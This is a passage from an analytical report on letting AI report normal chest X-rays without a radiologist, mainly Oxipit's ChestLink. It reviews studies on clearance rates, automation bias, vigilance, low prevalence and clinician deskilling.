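For chest X-rays, the argument is that many films are normal, the AI can identify the films it classifies with high confidence, reading time is scarce, and a radiologist's token check takes time without making anyone safer. Nash and colleagues base the UK case mainly on the shortage of readers, citing an estimate of 330,000 X-rays waiting more than 30 days for a report. AI works overnight and doesn't tire, so patients with normal films would get their results sooner and radiologists would reach the suspicious films sooner. Klenske reports the argument against token checks from Saurabh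 Jha, a chest radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, who asked what the point of AI is if a radiologist has to check every film.

Jha would let AI work alone on far more than normal films. In a debate at RSNA's 2025 meeting, described in Carey's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, Jha compared a chest X-ray to a white blood cell count, which a machine produces and no pathologist verifies. But a chest film, unlike a blood count, may show something nobody asked about, such as a broken shoulder. His opponent, Warren Gefter, said AI wasn't accurate or comprehensive enough to interpret chest X-rays on its own, but did well at identifying films with no actionable disease. RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays* reports that 68.4% of respondents to an informal poll sided with Gefter. That result is weak evidence about normal-only reporting, which Gefter treated as a separate and easier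 case.

### How ChestLink works

Oxipit's ChestLink does a narrower job than the company first intended. In 2018, Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands began working with Oxipit on automated reports for all kinds of chest X-rays. Oxipit says in its case study of the hospital that this proved premature because the software couldn't take enough clinical context into account. *How do medical institutions co-create artificial intelligence solutions with commercial startups?* (Grootjans, Krainska and Mehrizi, 2025) appears to describe the same project under pseudonyms. Hospital staff checked 100 of the AI's readings and found problems such as missed fractures. Radiologists and other customers said the software was most useful for screening out normal films, and in 2020 the company redesigned it to do that.

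ChestLink now handles a film in four steps:

1. It checks that the film is one it can accept. The patient must be an adult, standing upright, with the X-ray beam passing from back to front. This rules out children and most patients who are too ill to stand.
2. It searches the image for signs of disease. Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* puts the number of findings it can detect at 75.
3. It assesses how confident it can be that the film shows no "actionable" finding, meaning one that a doctor would need to do something about.
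4. If its confidence is high enough, it writes a normal report and files it in the hospital's image archive, and no radiologist reads the film. Otherwise the film goes to a radiologist.

The developers set the software to clear only the easiest cases, so a film that goes to a radiologist may well be normal. Oxipit describes the easiest cases as films that any radiologist would call normal. It also says that the software must establish "without any doubt" that the patient is healthy, which no threshold can guarantee.

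Oxipit recommends that hospitals introduce ChestLink in stages. The hospital first runs it on old films to see how many it would clear. The software then drafts reports on new films for staff to check. It reports alone only after these two stages.

ChestLink received its European certification, a CE mark in Class IIb, in March 2022. Under EU rules, diagnostic software belongs in Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in the stricter Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Hardian Health, a consultancy with no financial ties to Oxipit, infers in *Autonomous Radiology AI* that Oxipit persuaded its assessor, TÜV Rheinland, that a missed abnormality wouldn't be fatal. It finds this reasonable, because an X-ray that can wait three months in a backlog is hardly critical, and an emergency patient should have a CT scan anyway.

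That reasoning overlooks the fact that someone eventually reads a film in a backlog but may never read one that the AI has cleared, and a lung cancer missed for long enough can kill. Class IIb certification alone also doesn't show that a regulator has accepted autonomy, since at least three other chest X-ray products had the same classification without claiming to work alone. ChestLink differs from them in its certified intended use, under which no radiologist reports the films it clears. More recently, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, a Berlin company obtained a Class IIb mark for similar software in breast screening.

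### How much work it removes

The number of films ChestLink clears depends on the patients. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Detect Chest X-Rays with No Significant Findings*, Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues (2022) ran it on 9,579 primary care films from Oulu in Finland. Their team included one Oxipit employee. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested it on 1,529 patients from hospitals around Copenhagen. Oxipit's *Dr. Aditya Kale* is an interview with a radiologist who led a study of a year's films in Birmingham. Oxipit also gives figures for Leiden, and Journal of Cyber Policy's *Kaunas city polyclinic picks ChestLink to speed up preventative health checks* gives figures for an outpatient clinic in Lithuania.

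| Patients | Films that were normal | Films ChestLink could clear |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen hospitals | 28% | 8% |
| Birmingham hospitals | 45% | 10.5% |
| Leiden hospital | about 50% | 15–20% |
| Oulu primary care | 48% | 18% |
| Kaunas clinic | about 65% | 26% |

The Birmingham percentages exclude about 30% of the year's films, which were outside ChestLink's scope. ChestLink cleared about 7.5% of all the year's films. Many films are normal, especially outside hospitals, but the AI identifies only a minority of them as normal with high confidence. It cleared between 23% and 40% of the normal films in the four places where this share can be calculated.

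The hospital in Leiden takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, and its doctors used to spend three to four minutes on each. If ChestLink cleared 15% to 20% of them, it would save between 170 and 310 hours of doctors' time a year.

Most of that saving doesn't require removing the radiologist, though. The AI could draft the normal reports, and a radiologist could look at each film and approve the report. At the 10.8 seconds a film measured in the study of 18,680 X-rays, Leiden's radiologists would need 10 to 14 hours a year to look at the cleared films. If opening, viewing and signing took a minute per film, the total would still be under 80 hours. This is a problem for the premise about token checks, because a check that is only a glance takes little time, and one that lasts several minutes is more likely to catch something.

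Speed is a better reason to drop the check. A drafted report still has to wait for a radiologist to sign it, which may take days, whereas ChestLink could issue the report before the patient leaves the building. Kale also expects faster reports, but says more evidence is needed to show whether patients end up healthier.

Letting AI report normal films alone may also have drawbacks for the radiologists who read the rest. Nash and colleagues worry that a worklist without easy cases would be more tiring, that radiologists who rarely see normal films might become less confident in recognising them, and that trainees would get less practice. They suggest mixing some cleared films back in. At present the effect would be fairly small. In Oulu, removing the films ChestLink cleared would have reduced the share of normal films on the radiologists' list from 48% to 37%. The problem would become more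 serious if the software improved enough to clear most normal films.

### Where it reports alone

There is little public evidence that hospitals routinely let ChestLink issue final reports. Oxipit expected the first hospital to do so in early 2023. Its Kaunas announcement gives the share of films that the software can report on, but not how many it has reported. According to Sorainen, Oxipit's law firm, the diagnostics company Unilabs chose Oxipit's products for its European network in February 2025, but that doesn't show whether radiologists still check the results. The imaging company Sectra, which completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026, says that Oxipit's products are in use in several markets, but those products include tools that only assist radiologists.

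At the sites where the arrangement is clearer, a clinician is still involved. Leiden uses ChestLink but has not let it report alone, because the hospital understands Dutch law and the EU's AI Act to require a physician to validate the result. This account comes from Oxipit's own publicity, but the company has no obvious reason to invent that limitation. AuntMinnieEurope reports that the German Medical Institute in Cyprus chose a semi-autonomous version that fills in reports in advance. In Birmingham, Kale thought that full deployment "might be a step too far" and wanted to run the software in the background first, without affecting patients' reports.

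Gefter argued against autonomy at the RSNA debate, but he said AI was already working alone on normal chest films and in tuberculosis screening. Carey's account of the debate doesn't name any hospitals where this was happening. The claim is better documented for tuberculosis, one of several areas in which machines now do readings that people used to do.

### Three precedents

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. A primary care clinic takes the photographs, and the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months. No clinician has to interpret the images. In a trial of 900 patients at 10 primary care sites, the software detected about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about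 90% of the others.

A sensitivity of 87% was tolerable here because many people with diabetes miss their yearly eye examination, the disease usually develops slowly, and a patient the software misses should be back within a year. The developer had also tested the software prospectively in the kind of clinic that would use it. The same sensitivity would be far too low for AI-only chest X-ray reports.

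BoneXpert, from the Danish company Visiana, has been on the European market since 2009. It estimates the maturity of a child's skeleton from an X-ray of the hand, which doctors otherwise do by comparing the X-ray with pictures in an atlas. Doctors' estimates vary, so a consistent measurement is useful in itself. The software rejects images that it can't analyse, and a radiologist may still check the X-ray for signs of bone disease. BoneXpert therefore replaces only a measurement, so it resembles Jha's blood count more than a normal chest report does.

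In its 2021 guidelines on tuberculosis screening, the World Health Organization allows software to replace human readers of digital chest X-rays for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional, and the organisation rated the certainty of the evidence as low. It makes sense mainly because many places with a lot of tuberculosis have few people who can read the X-rays, and because a positive result leads to a laboratory test that can correct a false alarm. Missed cases remain a problem, but a programme that has no readers would miss more without the software.

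AI-only chest reporting in Europe has fewer of these advantages. The software has to rule out dozens of conditions instead of one, a normal result may end the investigation, and the patient has no set date for another X-ray. Without AI-only reporting, a radiologist would usually still report the X-ray, even if late. The precedents best support AI-only reporting where the radiologist's report would take weeks, or where patients return for regular checks, as some at the Kaunas clinic presumably do.

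### Confident errors

Case allocation requires a department to decide which cases the AI should report alone. Since radiologists have no agreed definition of a normal film, the software's developers largely make that decision for them. Nash and colleagues want professional bodies or regulators to set the boundaries before hospitals use these tools. They also want manufacturers to disclose the definitions they used.

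ChestLink's intended use partly avoids the problem by referring to "actionable" findings, but whether a finding is actionable depends on the patient. The radiologists in the Oulu study counted healed rib fractures as insignificant, which they usually are. In an elderly patient whose doctor suspects abuse, the same fractures could be the most important finding on the film, but an AI given only the image cannot distinguish that patient from one whose fractures are insignificant.

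Even with a perfect definition, the AI could still be confidently wrong. A model learns what normal looks like from its training films, and its confidence on an unfamiliar film may be badly misplaced. A rare disease or a new type of implant might resemble nothing it was trained on and still score as normal. Nash and colleagues also cite studies in which sensitivity was lower for patients from ethnic minorities. Under case allocation, radiologists see the films the AI is unsure about, so its confident mistakes go straight to the referrer.

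Those mistakes may also be worse than a radiologist's. In a 2024 Danish study, Plesner and colleagues found that AI's errors were often more clinically severe, probably because radiologists take the patient's situation into account. According to HCPLive, Plesner concluded that an AI issuing normal reports has to be more sensitive than a radiologist just to maintain the standard of care. Gefter would leave only high-certainty findings to the AI, as determined by validated measures of its uncertainty. He also thinks autonomy requires reliable, continuous detection of drift, which he says doesn't exist yet.

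Kale points out that a national rollout would multiply any error. In Birmingham, ChestLink cleared 7.5% of chest X-rays. If it cleared the same share of England's 8 million a year, it would report 600,000 films without a radiologist. In Oulu, the radiologists confirmed nine missed abnormalities among about 1,700 cleared films. At that rate, England would have about 3,200 missed abnormalities a year, most of them minor if the Oulu pattern held. Human readers would miss things on 600,000 films too, but they wouldn't all tend to miss the same things.

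Under the workflow Nash and colleagues propose, a GP who already suspects something is wrong could still ask for a radiologist's opinion. That option would help a patient much less if their GP ordered the film for reassurance and received a normal report.

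## Do clinicians catch the AI's mistakes?

Researchers have deliberately shown clinicians wrong AI output to test how often they notice the mistakes. The researchers are looking for automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine's output even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it.

Automation bias can lead a reader to report disease that isn't there after a false alarm, or to overlook disease after a false "normal". Knowable Magazine calls the second error automation complacency. When AI alone reports the normal films, a radiologist still reads every film the AI flags, so the dispute over checking the rest is about false normals. Much of the research, however, is about false alarms or doesn't separate the two errors.

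### An early test in mammography

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists had help from what they believed was an AI system. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave them a reason to trust it. The researchers had made 12 of the other 40 suggestions wrong.

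| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch says he expected the AI's wrong suggestions to mislead people, but was surprised that they misled even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice.

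These figures probably make the effect look larger than it was. The radiologists never rated the mammograms without suggestions, and the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder to rate. A rating one category off also counted as wrong, even if it would have made little difference to the patient. The percentages combine suggestions that were too high with those that were too low, so they can't show how often a radiologist accepted a falsely reassuring one.

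### Following a false alarm

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) examines false alarms from software already in routine use. Nine readers searched 20 MRI scans for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. They read every scan once with the software and once without it, at least four weeks apart. The software raised at least one false alarm on half of the scans.

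The three least experienced readers were certain that the falsely flagged spots were harmless in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only seven with it. Their recommendations for a follow-up MRI rose from nine to 21 when they used it. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it.

The software also helped the inexperienced readers, who went from finding 69% of real aneurysms to finding 100%. Many patients would accept some unnecessary follow-up scans in exchange for that. Two radiologists said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up a flag even when they doubted it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues described the same pressure in their thyroid example.

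Many of the readers assumed that a commercial product must have been set to catch nearly every aneurysm, and they worried little about any it might miss. The experiment couldn't show whether this trust was dangerous, because the researchers had chosen scans for the AI's false alarms and correct findings, not for aneurysms it had missed.

### Accepting a false "normal"

The closest experiment to a radiologist checking chest X-rays that an AI has labelled normal is small. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart. Half of the films showed lung cancer, and the radiologists had to say whether each patient needed a CT scan. They read the films without labels in the first session. In the other three, each film was labelled "Normal" or "Abnormal",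 supposedly by an AI, and the experimenter also read the label aloud. The researchers had chosen the labels themselves, marking four of the cancer films normal and eight of the healthy films abnormal.

Reading alone, the radiologists missed an estimated 2.7% of those four cancers. When the films were labelled "Normal", the same radiologists missed between 20.7% and 33.0% of them, depending on how the researchers presented the AI.

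The miss rate was highest when the radiologists believed the AI's result would stay in the patient's record. It was somewhat lower, at 26.7%, when they believed the result would be deleted, but that difference could be due to chance. It was lowest when the supposed AI also drew a box around the suspicious area on films it labelled abnormal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort, which left the radiologists more attention for the other films. But the session with boxes always came last, so the radiologists may have become more familiar with the films by then.

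The study's main weakness is its small size. The team analysed readings from only five radiologists, after excluding a sixth who had partly guessed the study's purpose, so each miss rate comes from 20 readings. The true rate behind the 33.0% could plausibly be from 21.5% to 46.9%. False alarms also misled the radiologists. They recommended unnecessary CT scans for about half of the eight healthy films when reading alone, and for at least 80% when the films were labelled "Abnormal".

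Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested how readers responded to real mistakes made by a commercial AI. Ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and then again six weeks later with the AI. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly flagged. On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI, or from about 10 of the 14 cancers to five or six.

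The same readers did better on false alarms, correctly clearing 21% of the wrongly flagged cases when reading alone and 39% with the AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers advise manufacturers to prioritize avoiding missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms on their own.

The readers may instead have just become more reluctant to recall anyone, since they recalled fewer women in both groups with the AI, and the AI session always came second. Eye tracking counts somewhat against this. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the readers' gaze changed only on cases where the AI was wrong, and the researchers think that readers searched less when the AI hadn't highlighted the right area. But the change was small. On the missed cancers, the rate at which readers' eyes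 settled on a point fell from 0.47 to 0.44 times a second, while sensitivity fell by almost half. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists with AI spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the AI has flagged the right place. Bernstein and colleagues also cite an experiment with older detection software, in which readers without the software found 46% of the cancers it had missed and a separate group using it found 21%. *The message matters* reviews further experiments with such software and also reports that readers miss more cancers when the software fails to mark them than when they have no software.

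### What a lower catch rate costs

Suppose an AI misses five abnormal scans. A reader who would catch 80% of them unaided would miss one on average. If that reader's catch rate falls to 30% after seeing the word "normal", the reader would miss 3.5 on average. The same calculation can be applied to the experiments.

| | Catch rate unaided | Catch rate after the AI's miss | Still missed, unaided rate | Still missed, lower rate |
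|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up example | 80% | 30% | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Taib and colleagues | 71% | 39% | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Bernstein and colleagues, worst case | 97% | 67% | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Older detection software | 46% | 21% | 2.7 | 4.0 |

A hospital would greatly overestimate the value of having radiologists check the AI if it judged by how well they read scans without the AI. In the made-up example, it would expect them to catch four of the five abnormal scans the AI missed, but they would catch 1.5 on average. The check would still help some patients, because all five scans would be missed if the AI reported alone. The experiments therefore support the critics who call the check weak, but don't show that it is worthless.

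Whether the remaining benefit justifies the time depends on how often the AI misses an abnormality. ChestLink missed nine in Oulu. A reader who caught 39% of them, the rate in the mammography experiment, would find three or four. At 10.8 seconds a film, viewing the 1,700 or so films the AI cleared would take about five hours. A reader who wasn't influenced by the AI's label and caught 71% would find six or seven in the same time. These figures are rough because they apply catch rates for breast cancers to chest abnormalities that were mostly minor.

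### Experience helps more with false alarms

In the aneurysm study, false alarms misled experienced readers less often. Dratsch and colleagues also found that inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. But the breast screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, missed many more of the cancers that the AI had missed.

One likely reason is that a false alarm points to a particular spot. An experienced reader can look there, recognise a harmless loop in an artery and reject the alarm. With a false "normal", the reader has to search the whole image to find what the AI missed.

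In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (October 2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. In the cancer cases, junior trainees chose the right next step 92% of the time when the estimate was right and 48% when it was much too low. Senior trainees scored 88% and 96%, so the low estimates did not measurably reduce their accuracy. This does not show that they would catch the AI's mistakes when reading images, because the descriptions had already told them what was in the breast and they only had to judge how worrying it was. They may be good at that and still overlook a faint tumour that no one has pointed out.

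In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones on X-rays of the arm and hand. The AI was wrong on nine of the 21 examinations. Participants gave an opinion, saw the AI's output and could then change their minds. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points among students and 4.3 among qualified radiographers. Students also reported changing their minds because of the AI more often than qualified radiographers did (32.7% of cases against 19.3%). The results are weak evidence about reporting in a hospital, because 43% of participants looked at the X-rays on a phone and only 3% used a diagnostic workstation.

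Teaching clinicians about AI may not be enough either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial of 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course in using AI. Those given advice with planted errors still reasoned less accurately than those given the unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when it was attributed to an AI as when it was attributed to a human expert. A radiologist who reads a scan after a colleague may therefore be swayed by the colleague's mistakes too, which is a reason to hide the first reader's opinion from the second in double reading.

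### Explanations help less than hoped

A team led by Sarah Jabbour tested whether clinicians are better at spotting an AI's mistakes when they can see why it reached its conclusion. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 572 hospital clinicians in 13 US states used written case notes and chest X-rays to judge whether patients with acute breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Their accuracy was 73% without AI and 61.7% with an AI that the researchers had deliberately biased. When the biased AI also showed which parts of the image it had relied on, accuracy was 63.9%, an increase that could be due to chance. Two-thirds of the clinicians hadn't known that AI could be biased in this way.

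A 2026 study from Milan was more encouraging. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that Filippo Pesapane and colleagues gave six breast radiologists 200 mammograms and shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's recommendation first, they followed the wrong ones 36.1% of the time. Adding a heatmap, which colours the areas that most influenced the AI, cut this to 17.8%. Forming their own opinion first gave the radiologists little protection. Without heatmaps, they still dropped a correct opinion for the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of cases.

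The heatmap result may not carry over to real mistakes. The heatmap session came last, when the radiologists had already read the same mammograms twice. The researchers had also altered the AI's recommendations, while the heatmaps presumably still showed its original analysis, so a radiologist could have spotted a planted error because the heatmap didn't match the recommendation. When an AI is really wrong, its heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis as its recommendation. If it wrongly calls a mammogram normal, the heatmap may not mark the tumour.

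Heatmaps can even make readers less accurate. In the study by Rainey and colleagues, participants' accuracy on abnormal X-rays fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after they saw the heatmap, then rose to 72.4% after they saw the AI's verdict. Dratsch has suggested showing readers the AI's confidence score, but this works only if the score is lower when the AI is wrong. On one abnormal X-ray in Rainey's study, the AI's wrong answer had a confidence score of 99.3%.

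Other kinds of explanation may do better. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found mixed results for methods such as heatmaps and more consistently good results for methods that make clinicians compare alternatives, for example by presenting evidence for and against a diagnosis or showing similar past cases. Two of the studies it identifies as most promising against automation bias had only 10 and 16 participants.

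### From the experiment to the reading room

Sánchez treats the experiments by Dratsch, Taib and their colleagues as evidence that wrong AI output can mislead readers, not as estimates of how much harm it does in practice. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the harm is smaller or larger in practice than in the experiments.

The AI was wrong far more often in the experiments than a hospital would tolerate. It was wrong on 30% of the 40 test mammograms in Dratsch's study and on 47% of the cases in Taib's, while ChestLink missed something on about 0.5% of the films it cleared in Oulu. With fewer AI errors, the overall drop in accuracy would be much smaller in practice, but clinicians could well catch a smaller share of them. Participants who see many mistakes have reason to become suspicious, and in Rainey's study trust in the AI fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale. A radiologist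 whose AI has been right on the last 200 films has no such warning, and may also find it hard to stay attentive.

Simulated tools could distort the results in either direction. Researchers who plant errors can make the AI miss an obvious tumour, which a good product might never do. If real products mostly miss faint abnormalities, radiologists would overlook many of them anyway, and the AI's influence would matter less than it did in Bernstein's study. Taib's study avoided this problem by using a real product's mistakes, and still found a large fall. But it tested only one company's software, on readers who had little experience working with AI.

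No patient was at risk in any of these experiments, and fear of missing a cancer might make a radiologist more careful at work than in a study. But Bernstein's radiologists often took part on days set aside for research or administration, when they were probably less tired than on a clinical shift. They also had no patient histories and only one view of each chest. In a hospital, a note about weight loss might give a radiologist a reason to doubt the AI.

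Studies that leave the AI's output unaltered have less alarming but inconsistent results. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), 10 trainees rated 223 breasts, then reconsidered their ratings after seeing a commercial AI's output. They changed 9.7% of their ratings, and the share of suspicious breasts that they rated as suspicious rose from 72.0% to 82.3%, with expert opinion as the standard. The trainees could see their original ratings, which may have made them less likely to defer to the AI, and no comparison group reconsidered without it. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, by contrast, AI support lowered readers' sensitivity by 7%, raised their specificity by 28% and cut the time per examination from 21 seconds to 13. Overall accuracy with AI is a separate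 question, because clinicians may gain more on the cases the AI gets right than they lose on those it gets wrong.

None of these experiments tested the exact job that AI-only reporting would remove, which is reading a list of only films that the AI has called normal. They also didn't test findings that the AI wasn't designed to detect. Bernstein's radiologists were looking only for possible lung lesions, as was the supposed AI. A radiologist who knows that the AI doesn't look for broken shoulders might check the shoulders as carefully as before, or might see the word "normal" and sign the report.

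## Can clinicians stay attentive to a tool that is nearly always right?

A more accurate AI harms fewer patients, but a person checking it is more likely to miss the mistakes that remain. Engineers encountered this problem decades before radiologists did.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty of staying attentive to reliable automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mostly about industrial plants and partly about aircraft. Designers automate a process because they think human operators are unreliable, then leave the operators the tasks the designers couldn't automate. Usually that means watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

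Bainbridge expected people to be bad at monitoring a system that rarely goes wrong. She cited experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Having radiologists sign drafted normal reports may not keep them attentive either. Operators also lose skills they don't use. The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may require the most spending on training.

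Her argument doesn't fully apply to radiology. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people in the classic attention experiments were looking for brief signals, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A radiologist won't miss a tumour by looking away for a second, but may still stop searching too soon.

One reason people stop paying attention to a machine is that it has been reliable so far. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at detecting failures when reliability was constant, an effect psychologists call complacency. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied.

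Competing work therefore seems to be a large part of the problem. A radiologist checking films that the AI has cleared also has a queue of suspicious scans that more obviously need attention. Checking the cleared films in a separate, uninterrupted session might help. A warning to be careful probably wouldn't help much. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices, that simple practice doesn't overcome it, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

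### Rare targets are easier to miss

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. When a target is unlikely, people seem to want stronger evidence before they report one, and they stop searching earlier, both of which are usually sensible in everyday life.

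Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect on radiologists at work. Over nine months, they mixed 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's normal screening list. This raised the prevalence of cancer on the list from about 0.3% to only 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising a test case. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one session, knowing it was a study.

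The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their ordinary work and 12% in the test session. All six radiologists in the test session found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work, so those seven can't have been too faint to see. False alarms were less common in ordinary work (20% against 27%), but that difference could be due to chance.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients appeared to be real, which makes the result more striking. But people may also search harder when they know they are being tested, and the study can't separate this effect from that of prevalence.

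### Three missed cancers a year

An AI that finds most cancers makes cancer much rarer among the images it calls normal. In England, readers of screening mammograms must read at least 5,000 a year, and readers in the UK study *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* averaged 6,000. A large Swedish trial of AI-supported screening, which Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) describe in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, detected cancer in about six women in every 1,000. If six in every 1,000 women have cancer, 5,000 mammograms would include 30 cancers, and an AI that finds 90% of them would miss three.

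The table shows how many of the missed cancers the reader would catch in a year. It uses the catch rates from the study by Taib and colleagues, 71% for readers alone and 39% for readers with the AI.

| Share of cancers the AI finds | Cancers it misses | Reader catches, at 71% | Reader catches, at 39% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 99% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

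The 90% tool misses a cancer about once every four months, and the reader, at the lower rate, catches about one of these a year. With the 99% tool, the same reader would check 5,000 mammograms a year and catch a missed cancer about once every eight years. Patients are still much better off with the better tool, but checking its results takes just as long and catches far fewer cancers.

Three missed cancers a year give the reader almost no practice in recognising what the AI overlooks. The feedback is also poor, because if the reader misses the cancer too, nobody finds out until the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening, possibly years later.

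The reader's expectations also change, because cancer is so rare among the mammograms the AI clears. If the AI wrongly flags 5% of healthy women, it clears about 4,725 of the 5,000 mammograms, and fewer than one in 1,000 of those shows cancer. The radiologists in the hospital study missed 30% of cancers when cancer was about 16 times as common as it is among the cleared mammograms. Evans and colleagues didn't test a prevalence this low, so the miss rate might be higher still or about the same.

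Some radiologists think experience with a tool makes them more careful. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an interview study about chest X-rays, they described learning where the AI tends to be wrong and rechecking those areas. This is plausible for false alarms. The mammography reader in the example would see about 250 a year, and would learn which harmless shadows the AI flags long before learning which cancers it misses.

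The reader would also struggle to notice if the tool got worse. Suppose a software update doubled the AI's misses from three a year to six. At the 39% rate, the reader would go from catching about one a year to about two, an increase that could easily be chance. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a similar warning from the radiologist Paola Clauser, who wrote that even experienced readers used to a good AI might overlook changes after an update. She recommends regular local audits.

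### Do clinicians lose the skill?

A clinician's check is less useful if the clinician's own ability declines. The best-known evidence of such a decline comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marked possible growths on the screen, but it was switched on only on certain days. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

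The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found about as many advanced adenomas per patient as before, so the adenomas they no longer found were probably the less dangerous ones.

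There are good reasons to doubt that the AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study nearly doubled. Busier doctors with a different mix of patients might find fewer adenomas regardless of AI. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those initial rates had been high partly by chance.

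Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than before they had any help. If they had merely come to depend on the AI's marks, they should have done well when the marks were there. A general loss of care could explain both figures, but so could a change in patients or workload.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over an average of 27.6 years. The doctors may have kept the skill but used it less carefully. In a letter with the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise less of what the AI does reliably and give more attention to other things, such as viewing the whole bowel lining. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let doctors lose the skills they need to work without AI. In their reply, Budzyń and his co-authors call their study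 hypothesis-generating.

A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could be due to chance. Less experienced doctors improved while they used AI, but afterwards they were no better or worse than before, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

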